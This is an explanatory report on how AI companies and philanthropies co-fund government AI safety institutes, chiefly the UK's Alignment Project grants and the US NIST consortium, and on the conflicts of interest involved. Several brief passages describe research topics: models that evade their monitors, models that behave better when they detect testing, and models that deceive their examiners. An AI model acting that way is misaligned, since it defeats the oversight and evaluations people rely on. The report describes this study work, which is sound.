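# Company and Philanthropic Money in Government AI Safety Institute Programs

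## What are government AI safety institutes, and what counts as co-funding them?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, study their risks and, in some cases, pay outside researchers to work on the same problems. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US Center), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research partly through CIFAR, a research organisation.

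Governments pay for these institutes, but not for all of their work. Philanthropies, investors and AI companies supply some programs with cash, computing credits, staff time or access to models, and some of those companies make the models that the institutes test. Here, co-funding means any such support, and a tested firm is a company whose models an institute evaluates. People in medicine have long asked whether co-funding compromises a public body's findings or its choice of what to study, but the question is new in AI.

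### What the institutes do

AISI tests the most powerful models before they are released, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These tests depend on the developer giving institute staff access to an unreleased model. The staff look for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and for ways around the model's safeguards. They report their findings to the company while it can still act on them. In October 2026, the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

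Testing after release can be simpler. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the models without asking permission. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. To test a closed model before release, however, the institute needs the developer to give it access.

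AISI also publishes research beyond tests of particular products, such as a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. It gives grants too. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 per project for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure, as described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international grant program with outside backers.

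The US Center started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. But Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the office permanent, said it had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Center manages voluntary agreements under which it assesses developers' models and gives them feedback. It also evaluates foreign models, and has published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. NIST separately runs a membership consortium through which companies and other organisations contribute to its AI work.

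### Testing without a licence to grant

Developers don't need a license from AISI or the US Center to sell an AI model, and neither body can order a model off the market. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, noted that AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to the US Center. (Transformer is a news outlet that covers AI and whose main funder is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving.) By mid-October the British government had gone no further than "examining stronger legal protections", in WAM's words.

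Voluntary agreements can also become less visible to the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed from its website a section on the US Center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

The US government can stop a model by other means, but that power lies outside the US Center, the office that tests models. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The US Center seems to have tested the Anthropic system days before it went offline, but Transformer's reporting suggests the tests had little effect on the decision, which a handful of senior officials and business leaders fought over.

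Congress may write the US Center into law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would protect the center from abolition by a hostile administration without making it a regulator. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license the private organisations that audit AI models, but not the models themselves. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

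AISI lacks legal power, but its findings can still affect the firms it tests. Transformer reports that AISI feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An adverse result can have effects well beyond AISI through these channels, so a tested firm has reason to care about it.

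### What the public pays

DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26, then £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30 (£240 million). The department described this as funding to maintain current operations, and warned that all such figures are a guide and may differ from what it actually spends.

HM Treasury has since announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), issued four days before the October Budget. It did not state over how many years the money would be spent, although it spread £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years in the same package. The Budget repeated the £120 million, and the account in Professional Security's *Budget comments* gives no period either. Until the period is known, any annual figure that includes the money is a guess. Spread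 evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year; spent in one year, it would raise that year's budget to £180 million and leave the other two unchanged.

The American sums are much smaller. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and directed "up to $10,000,000" of it through the US Center, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That was a ceiling, but FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the office received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer put the year's total closer to $15 million because it also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.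 By Transformer's count, AISI had almost six times the US Center's funding and more than three times its staff.

The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would expand the evaluation of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of the most capable ("frontier") models. Congress has not approved the request. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. He told the July hearing that the real need was probably closer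 to $100 million.

### The forms that outside support takes

Cash can reach a government program in two ways. With pooled funding, contributors pay into one fund and a single decision-maker spends it. If a foundation gives £1 million to a government research fund and the fund's panel awards it along with taxpayers' money, nobody can tell which grant the foundation paid for. With parallel funding, the funders share a call for proposals but each pays its own grantees on its own terms. The ministry might fund twelve applicants, and the foundation three others.

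Neither pooled nor parallel funding is obviously safer. Pooling keeps a contributor out of decisions about individual awards if it has no seat on the panel, but it leaves the whole program exposed if a large contributor threatens to leave. Parallel funding openly gives each funder control of its own share and doesn't affect control of the public share, but the program as a whole can still tilt towards the private funders' interests if they provide most of the money.

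Other support comes in kind, as goods, services, staff time or access. Credits are the form most like money. A cloud company may give researchers prepaid use of its computers, and an AI developer may give prepaid use of its models, valued at the price it charges customers. The AI Biosecurity Lab, a new British institution for detecting biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff time is harder to price. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London life-sciences company, are to contribute expertise and research support to the same lab, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

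Access to data and models is harder to classify as co-funding. AISI's recruitment pitch promises staff "priority access to top models". When a developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model so that AISI can test it, the developer is submitting to an evaluation, and it would be odd to call that a donation. When it gives the same access for a separate government research project, it is making an in-kind contribution, because the project would otherwise have to buy that access or do without. In practice, one company may provide both kinds of access, and a single deal can mix forms of support. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body techUK, described the Biosecurity Lab's support as "credits and access".

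### Why the arrangement creates a conflict

The institutes need money, computing power and detailed knowledge of how the models work, and the firms they test have all three. These firms also employ many of the people who could do the testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. AISI has had some success in recruiting, with over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the institutes refused all help from industry, their research would be slower or worse, and the public would be worse off.

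The same firms have a stake in what the institutes find. A bad result before release can delay a product or strengthen the case for regulation. But a developer with good safeguards gains from a credible examiner, and any developer may welcome hard scrutiny of its rivals. techUK had asked for more public money for AISI before the Budget, and counted the £120 million as a win. Firms therefore have a motive to influence the institutes' work, though the direction can vary from firm to firm, and the motive alone doesn't show that any of them has acted on it.

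### Three meanings of independence

People who disagree about whether co-funding compromises an institute often mean different things by independence. One meaning is that the institute's findings would be the same, and reach the public in the same form, whoever had paid. A funder could undermine this by getting a number changed, a sentence softened, or a report delayed until after a launch. Governments can interfere too. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the US Center from publishing its model assessments. A missing report from a co-funded body is therefore weak evidence against the co-funder until somebody has ruled out the government.

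Another meaning is influence over the agenda, or which questions get studied. Suppose a company pays for ten projects on training models to refuse harmful requests, and nobody pays for one on whether the company's managers overrule their own safety staff. All ten papers may be honest and correct, but the public still knows less than it should about the second subject. This influence is hard to detect because one has to know what the institute would have studied without the money. Somebody always sets the agenda, and elected governments are entitled to do so. The minister who renamed AISI in February 2025, for example, told the UK Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The worry is that a firm whose models the institute tests might make such choices instead, or make some of them cheaper for the government than others.

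The last meaning concerns whether outsiders, who see only what the institute makes public, have good reason to trust it. An institute could resist every pressure and still fail here if it kept the terms of its agreements secret and gave outsiders no way to check. An institute with flawless published rules could also earn trust it didn't deserve. Transformer pointed out that the documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Readers who learn of AISI's findings from those documents are relying on the tested company's account of how it was tested.

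## Who paid for the Alignment Project, and what did the money buy?

The Alignment Project pays researchers outside government to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI handles the applications. The project lists sixteen backers, including AISI itself, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amounts have been published for only three of them.

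### From £15 million to £27 million

The project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Private funders would also invest in companies with commercial ideas for solving alignment problems.

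This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But one of the project's backers, a British public body called the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds high-risk research, already had a far larger program of its own, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

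In February 2026 six more backers joined and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total and 47% of the £12 million added that month. The other £6.4 million or so came from Microsoft, the remaining newcomers and any earlier backer that increased its contribution, so Microsoft gave no more than that amount.

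### Who the backers are

In the table below, "not disclosed" means that the announcements and project documents give no figure. A backer may have published one elsewhere.

| Backer | Type | Joined | Form of support | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | July 2025 | Grants, staff time | Not disclosed |
| Canadian institute | Canadian government | July 2025 | Grants, paid through CIFAR | Up to $1 million |
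| CIFAR | Research organisation | July 2025 | Runs the Canadian grants | No separate amount disclosed |
| UK Research and Innovation | UK public research funder | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| ARIA | UK public research funder | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AWS | Cloud company | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | AI company | July 2025 | Computing resources | Not disclosed |
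| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit funder | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture investor | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | AI company | February 2026 | Cash grant | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft | Technology company | February 2026 | "Funding", not specified further | Not disclosed |
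| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australian government | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic fund | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Sympatico Ventures | Venture investor | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Non-profit | February 2026 | Helps administer OpenAI's grant | Not disclosed |

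Between £16 million and £21 million of the £27 million is therefore not attributed to any backer in published figures. The range depends on whether the total includes AWS's credits. The most important missing figure is AISI's own contribution. Without it, nobody outside the project can tell whether taxpayers paid for most of the research or a small part of it.

Anthropic's contribution is nearly as unclear. In a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduced, the company wrote that it was "contributing compute resources" but didn't give their value. These may be credits for using Anthropic's own models. The project's website now offers researchers cloud computing and "API credits" (model credits), but it doesn't name the company that supplies the credits.

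Tested firms paid at least 21% of the £27 million, which is the share from OpenAI, the only one with a published figure. Public and private backers can also share personnel. Months after the first grants, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

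### What the total includes

It isn't clear whether the £27 million is all cash. At the launch, the computing credits seem to have been extra. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) told applicants that £15 million was "available for distribution" to successful proposals and described the computing budget separately. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) also listed AWS's £5 million as an addition to the fund. In February, however, AISI described the enlarged funding as support for "people, time, compute and collaboration", which could cover credits as well as cash.

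Dividing £27 million by sixty projects gives a mean award of £450,000, more than twice the largest grant available from AISI's Challenge Fund. If the £27 million includes AWS's full £5 million in credits, the other £22 million comes to about £367,000 per project, and OpenAI's share of that £22 million is 25%. If the credits are extra, the backers offered up to £32 million in all, not counting whatever Anthropic supplied.

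The UK AI Security Institute describes a fund of over £27 million on the project's home page, backed by "governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders". Any venture capital in that total is investment rather than grant funding, because venture investors take a stake in the companies they support.

Official statements also differ on how much of the money is committed. In February the government called the £27 million "available". In March, Narayan (2026) described a consortium "distributing up to £27m" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. By August, the project had stated on its website that it had awarded over £27 million to over sixty projects in the first round. The £450,000 mean depends on the website's figures being correct.

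### How the money reaches researchers

Researchers applied through an online portal run by DSIT. Grants go to a host organisation, usually the university or non-profit that employs the lead researcher. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, minor equipment, cloud computing, travel and overheads. It doesn't cover lobbying or equipment meant to outlast the project. The institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that hosts normally receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones.

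The backers share a portal, but each funding agreement is between the host and "the funder(s)", so a backer could pay its own grantees without pooling its money with the others. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the program in general. A researcher with a two-year plan was therefore a better fit for one of the other backers than for AISI.

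Canada's contribution is the clearest case of parallel funding. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR put four Canadian projects into its own research program, and that each will receive $165,000 for one year. The four awards total $660,000 of the $1 million commitment. CIFAR may extend the projects for a second year, but extending all four would require more money or smaller awards, because a second year at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million.

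As OpenAI describes it, its grant is more like pooled funding. The company wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new program or changing how the project chose among them. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit that manages research funds for donors, is "supporting the grant's administration".

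That phrase doesn't make clear whether the money passes through government accounts. OpenAI could pay DSIT, with Renaissance handling the transfer, or Renaissance could hold the money and pay the researchers' host institutions itself. The second arrangement seems somewhat more likely, because the project's rules allow agreements with funders other than AISI, and a payment to a department would leave an intermediary with little to do. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has confirmed it in their announcements. Under the second arrangement, a grantee's contract may be with a private body spending money from a company that AISI tests, rather than with the British government.

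### The sixty projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded sixty, in eight countries. That is about one application in thirteen, though nearly 60% of the shortlisted teams succeeded. (Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.)

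At the mean award of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The extra £12 million that arrived in February would pay for another 27, with OpenAI's part covering about twelve of them. Actual awards range from £50,000 to £1 million, so these are rough estimates, and AISI hasn't said which projects would have gone unfunded without the extra money.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component generates hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how trustworthy it is, which should help it separate fact from opinion.

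Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Developers train a model with an optimiser, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its performance. Many sets of weights can perform well, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will reach. The Stanford project will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, at a scale large enough to be informative. If it works, developers might be able to steer training towards models that behave safely rather than ones that only appear to.

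The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of their questions concerns memory. Unlike a human employee, an AI system can be made to forget past interactions, which may give its designers new ways to shape its behaviour.

The Canadian grants are smaller but fund research on similar topics. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, for example, is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a language model fails when failures are too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

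It is too early to judge most of this research. Projects that started around the February announcement and run for six to 24 months would finish between August 2026 and early 2028. Because the hosts are paid in arrears, much of the £27 million has probably not been spent yet.

### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the sixty grants, it promised to open applications for the next round that summer. In March, AISI's page on the project's research topics, *Our priority research areas*, still gave that timetable. By 13 August, AISI had posted a different notice on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*: "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It added that it expected to run further academic grant programs.

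The notice gives no reason, and no public explanation seems to have appeared by early October. The simplest possibility is that the first round used up the money. The website describes the full £27 million as awarded, and OpenAI had intended its contribution for the round then under way. A second round would then have needed new donations or more public funding. AISI could perhaps have paid for a smaller round from its own budget, but it may have had other priorities.

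It is also possible that some backers declined to pay again, or that AISI decided a sixteen-member coalition wasn't worth the effort. The notice is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the program's future depended on its backers or was still under AISI's control.

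## Could the Alignment Project's funders influence which research was chosen?

The Alignment Project's rules allowed its funders to score applications by their own standards. No public record shows which funders did so, or whether their scores ever changed a result. OpenAI joined too late to have had much influence on the first round. It is still unclear what part Anthropic and the other founding backers played in the selection.

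### From 800 applications to sixty grants

Applications closed on 10 September 2025. Researchers first confirmed that they worked for a university, a non-profit or an eligible company. They then sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) screened out ineligible applicants and passed the remaining forms to specialists it calls "AISI Research Sponsors", who judged the quality of the ideas. Given their title, the sponsors were probably AISI's own staff.

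To pass the sponsors' first cut, a proposal had to be relevant to the project's aims, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team had to look capable of delivering it. About seven in eight applications were rejected at this stage. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) guidance to applicants, scoring by funders appears only at the next stage, so AISI seems to have made the largest cut on its own.

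Each shortlisted team then worked for three or four weeks with a sponsor, who could help narrow the question, improve the methods and match the budget to the plan. This gave AISI's staff a good deal of influence over the content of the research, more than any outside funder is known to have had. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will tend to want it to win. The rule did not cover funders' interests, for which applicants had only a general assurance that AISI would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards.

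A separate panel assessed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the decisions. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it credited "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be the same two bodies under different names. In its rules and announcement, AISI didn't name the members of either body or say whether a backer's employee could sit on them.

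Of the five criteria, actionability comes closest to companies' interests. Applicants had to consider how their research would meet "industry or regulatory needs" in developing or deploying AI safely. A method that only regulators wanted would still qualify. A proposal arguing that companies shouldn't deploy some kind of system at all might have found the criterion harder to meet, since it treats development and deployment as the goal. But AISI also counted useful insights for policymakers as a sign of relevance, so the criteria don't seem to be a test of usefulness to AI companies.

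### Two statements about the funders' role

The guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI wrote that only "certain funders" might add their own scoring. When OpenAI announced its grant, it wrote that its funding did not "influence the existing process". The order of events mostly reconciles these statements.

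AISI planned to tell applicants the results between 5 and 19 November 2025. OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026). Nine days earlier, the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, had announced an award to three of its researchers, so AISI had settled at least some grants before OpenAI's support became public. OpenAI noted that reviewers had already vetted the proposals by the time of its announcement. Although every funder formally had the right to score proposals, OpenAI seems to have joined too late to use it.

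Somebody still had to decide which extra proposals the new money would fund, about 27 at the mean award. If the panel had already ranked all 101 shortlisted proposals, the extra money just moved the cut-off down the list, and no donor had a choice to make. If there was no ranking, somebody picked those 27 from the roughly 68 that the original £15 million couldn't cover, and AISI may have known by then who was paying. AISI hasn't said whether the panel ranked the shortlist, and neither AISI nor OpenAI has said when they began discussing the grant.

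I would put more weight on the founding backers, since OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI.

Anthropic, AWS, Schmidt Sciences and the other funders were already in the coalition when AISI wrote the scoring rule, and they could have used it on every shortlisted proposal. CIFAR, a founding backer, seems to have applied a standard of its own. All four of its grants went to Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of them work. AISI had no nationality rule, so the preference for Canadians presumably came from the Canadian side.

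That is an ordinary preference for a national funder. A low score from Anthropic would be more concerning, because Anthropic makes models that AISI tests. Anthropic contributed computing resources, so it may have scored only the requests for those, or nothing.

The effect of any such score would also depend on how AISI combined it with the others. If each funder scored proposals only to decide where its own contribution went, an applicant Anthropic scored poorly would lose Anthropic's support but could still get a grant from AISI. If the scores went into a common ranking, one funder's low score could keep a proposal from getting any funding. According to the guidance, final decisions follow from the panel's and funders' reviews, which is consistent with either arrangement.

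Funders may also have seen the proposals. Applicants had to let AISI "and partners" process the data in their forms, and both AISI and the partners could remove applicants who failed due diligence. The stated grounds for failure were financial instability, fraud risk and ineligibility, so this rule did not let them reject research because of its subject. But the data permission was broad enough to let a company in the coalition read the research plans of academics who study its products. It is not known whether any company did so.

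### What the grant terms allow

A funder can also affect research after choosing it, through the contract. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, grants from DSIT and AISI come with a standard, non-negotiable agreement, and the page links to a copy. Other funders "may issue different terms and conditions", so two researchers in the same program could have different rights over their own work. Applicants could read only the government's terms in advance.

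Applicants asked which organisation was ultimately paying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replied that the money came from a coalition of partners led by AISI. This was accurate but of limited use to applicants who wanted to know whose terms would apply.

AISI was more definite about intellectual property. Grantees own their work, and the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it, which it can pass on to others. (AISI called the licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable.) The licence isn't exclusive, so grantees can also license their work to anyone else. AISI didn't specify who holds the licence, given that the Alignment Project is a coalition of sixteen organisations. On a broad reading, OpenAI or Anthropic could use a grantee's method without paying. That would benefit them, but it would be little cause for concern, since a technique for making AI systems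 safer does little good unless the companies that build them adopt it.

Publication matters more. At a webinar in August 2025, someone asked whether papers would need approval, "given that it sounds like there are multiple funders in the background". AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and its funding source. It expected ordinary reporting rules to apply to most grants, with further limits on commercial or sensitive information where venture investors were involved. It also told applicants to "clarify any requirements with the funder before disseminating results".

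None of this gives a funder a veto or guarantees researchers the right to publish. AISI would have given up little by guaranteeing that right if it expected no restrictions on academic grants. Flexibility can be useful because some alignment research could help an attacker, for example by showing how a model evades its monitors, and a funder may have good reason to want publication delayed. A start-up that has sold shares to an investor will also have trade secrets to protect. Narrow exceptions could cover these cases, but AISI left the whole question to individual agreements.

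Funders also have some financial leverage. If a grantee can't finish a project, the funder may, after a formal review, end the grant or ask for part of the money back. Most research funders have a clause like this, and the risk of influence is small when the milestones are clear. The risk would be larger if a funder could call a project unfinished because it disliked the results, and AISI's answers to applicants don't rule that out for other funders' contracts.

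### Advisers with ties to a backer and a grantee

The AI Security Institute says that seven outside advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The website lists one or two affiliations for each, but some have other ties that are relevant to the choice of research.

| Adviser | Main affiliation listed | Tie to a backer, tested firm or grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila | Founded LawZero, which won a grant |
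| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | On OpenAI's board when the project launched |
| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | Works at a tested firm that is not a backer |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | AISI pointed applicants to Redwood's research ideas |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Simons Institute and UC Berkeley | None listed |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | None listed |
| Marcelo Mattar | New York University | None listed |

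Official descriptions of the advisers' power vary. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which described the project as "guided" by the board. By February 2026 the UK government was describing it as "led by" the board. The selection rules don't support "led by". Under them, the sponsors, the panel and the selection board make the decisions, and the only practical task mentioned for advisers is to support researchers who have already won grants. AISI hasn't named its expert reviewers, so individual advisers may have been among them.

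Transformer identified Kolter as an OpenAI board member when the project launched, nearly seven months before OpenAI announced its grant. The project's website lists only his university post. He could have steered the research agenda towards subjects that suited OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that he did, and OpenAI wasn't yet a backer when AISI published the agenda. He could also have encouraged OpenAI to support a program he already knew, which would be unremarkable. The website should still have listed his board seat.

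Bengio's tie to LawZero is more direct. AISI named him as the founder when it announced the grant, but didn't say whether he had stepped aside from any discussion of LawZero's proposal. The general assurance about conflicts of interest may well have covered him, but AISI has published no recusal rule that sets out what advisers must declare or when they must withdraw.

Neither overlap is evidence of wrongdoing. Few people know enough about alignment to advise such a fund, and most of them work for organisations that might apply to it or pay for it. A ban on all such ties would leave AISI with less knowledgeable advisers. Bengio's tie also has little to do with company influence, since LawZero is a non-profit.

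### The research agenda and the awards

AISI published a research agenda when it opened applications. Projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to build systems that don't try. AISI's own teams seem to have shaped most of the detail. In its introduction on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, The Alignment Project explained that many of the questions concerned "scalable oversight / debate" because AISI's teams or their collaborators had concentrated on those areas. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Debate is one way to do this, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer.

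The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also said it had deliberately picked areas that other safety researchers underrated. This is some evidence that the agenda wasn't written to suit the companies, which already pay for the alignment research they think most useful. However, AISI referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Anthropic, which both backed the project and had its models tested by AISI. The lists were only suggestions, and anyone working on alignment would probably have found them anyway.

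In announcing its grant, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. Many of the known awards are for conceptual or theoretical work. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, and John Duchi leads a project on the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak won a grant to study misalignment and trust in dealings between people and AI, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

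The agenda came before OpenAI's funding, so the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the awards. OpenAI more likely gave money to a program whose priorities it already shared. Such funding can still shift the balance of research without any funder asking for a change, if companies add millions to programs they like and nothing to others.

Some of the funded work could embarrass AI companies. The ELLIS Institute team is studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that somebody is testing it. If models behave better when they notice a test, companies' published safety results, and AISI's own, are less reassuring than they look. The ELLIS Institute named DSIT as the funder of this two-year grant, which pays for five full-time researchers. Testing was also on the agenda from the start, and the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* invited work on testing models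 that might actively try to deceive their examiners.

So whatever influence the backers had, it didn't keep the project away from uncomfortable technical questions. But the companies need answers to those questions too, and a project about the companies themselves would be a harder test. Suppose a political scientist wanted to study how often AI companies release a model after their own safety staff have advised against it. AISI accepted proposals on governance, policy and international relations if they fitted its priorities, and it was open to subjects beyond its list. But both of its main problems concern the behaviour of AI systems. The political scientist would have had to argue that a company's decisions are part of preventing dangerous behaviour, and a strict reviewer could have rejected the proposal as out of scope without any pressure from a funder.

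Announcements by AISI and the grantees' institutions describe at least nine of the sixty projects, and none of the nine is about how AI companies behave. The closest is the work by Bergemann and Morris, who hope to give policymakers and developers better tools for governing AI, but that work is about governing AI systems rather than companies.

Nine projects are too few to show whether any of the sixty examined company conduct. If three did, a random nine would miss all three about 61% of the time, and these nine aren't random, since press offices chose which awards to publicise. Even if none of the sixty did, there would be an innocent explanation, because a fund for alignment research will mostly attract people who study alignment. AISI's announcement doesn't break down the 800 applications by subject, so nobody outside the project can tell whether researchers proposed to study the companies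 and were turned down, or whether no one proposed it.

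## What do companies contribute to the US consortium, and what do they get?

Companies that join the NIST consortium contribute mainly expertise and staff time. In return, they get to help work out how AI systems should be measured. Some of them also make systems that the US Center tests. NIST has published very little about the consortium's work, so outsiders can't tell how much any member has influenced its guidance.

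### How the consortium formed

NIST called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, the day after the US government announced its AI Safety Institute (now the US Center). President Biden had just issued an executive order giving NIST several new tasks, such as writing guidance on generative AI and developing benchmarks for AI capabilities. NIST (2023) expected to "rely heavily" on industry and other outside groups to carry them out. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later said the institute's work couldn't be "done in a bubble separate from industry", FedScoop reported.

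NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited any organisation with something to contribute. Applicants sent a letter describing the role they wanted, their expertise and the products or data they would bring. NIST promised to choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, which left officials little room to favour a particular company but also no obvious way to balance companies with their critics.

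NIST received over 600 letters by 15 January 2024, and the consortium had more than 200 members by 8 February. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google all joined, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The member list from NIST (2024) also includes the AI-testing non-profit METR, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the New York Public Library and the defence company Northrop Grumman. Later in 2024, the institute agreed to test models from two members, OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

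### What members put in

In its 2023 notice, NIST asked members for:

- expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), fairness, psychometrics and economics
- models, data or products that could help to show how to make AI safe and trustworthy
- infrastructure for consortium projects
- space and support for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

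An organisation didn't need to offer all of these. A university could join with expertise alone, for example, and a company could bring data or a product.

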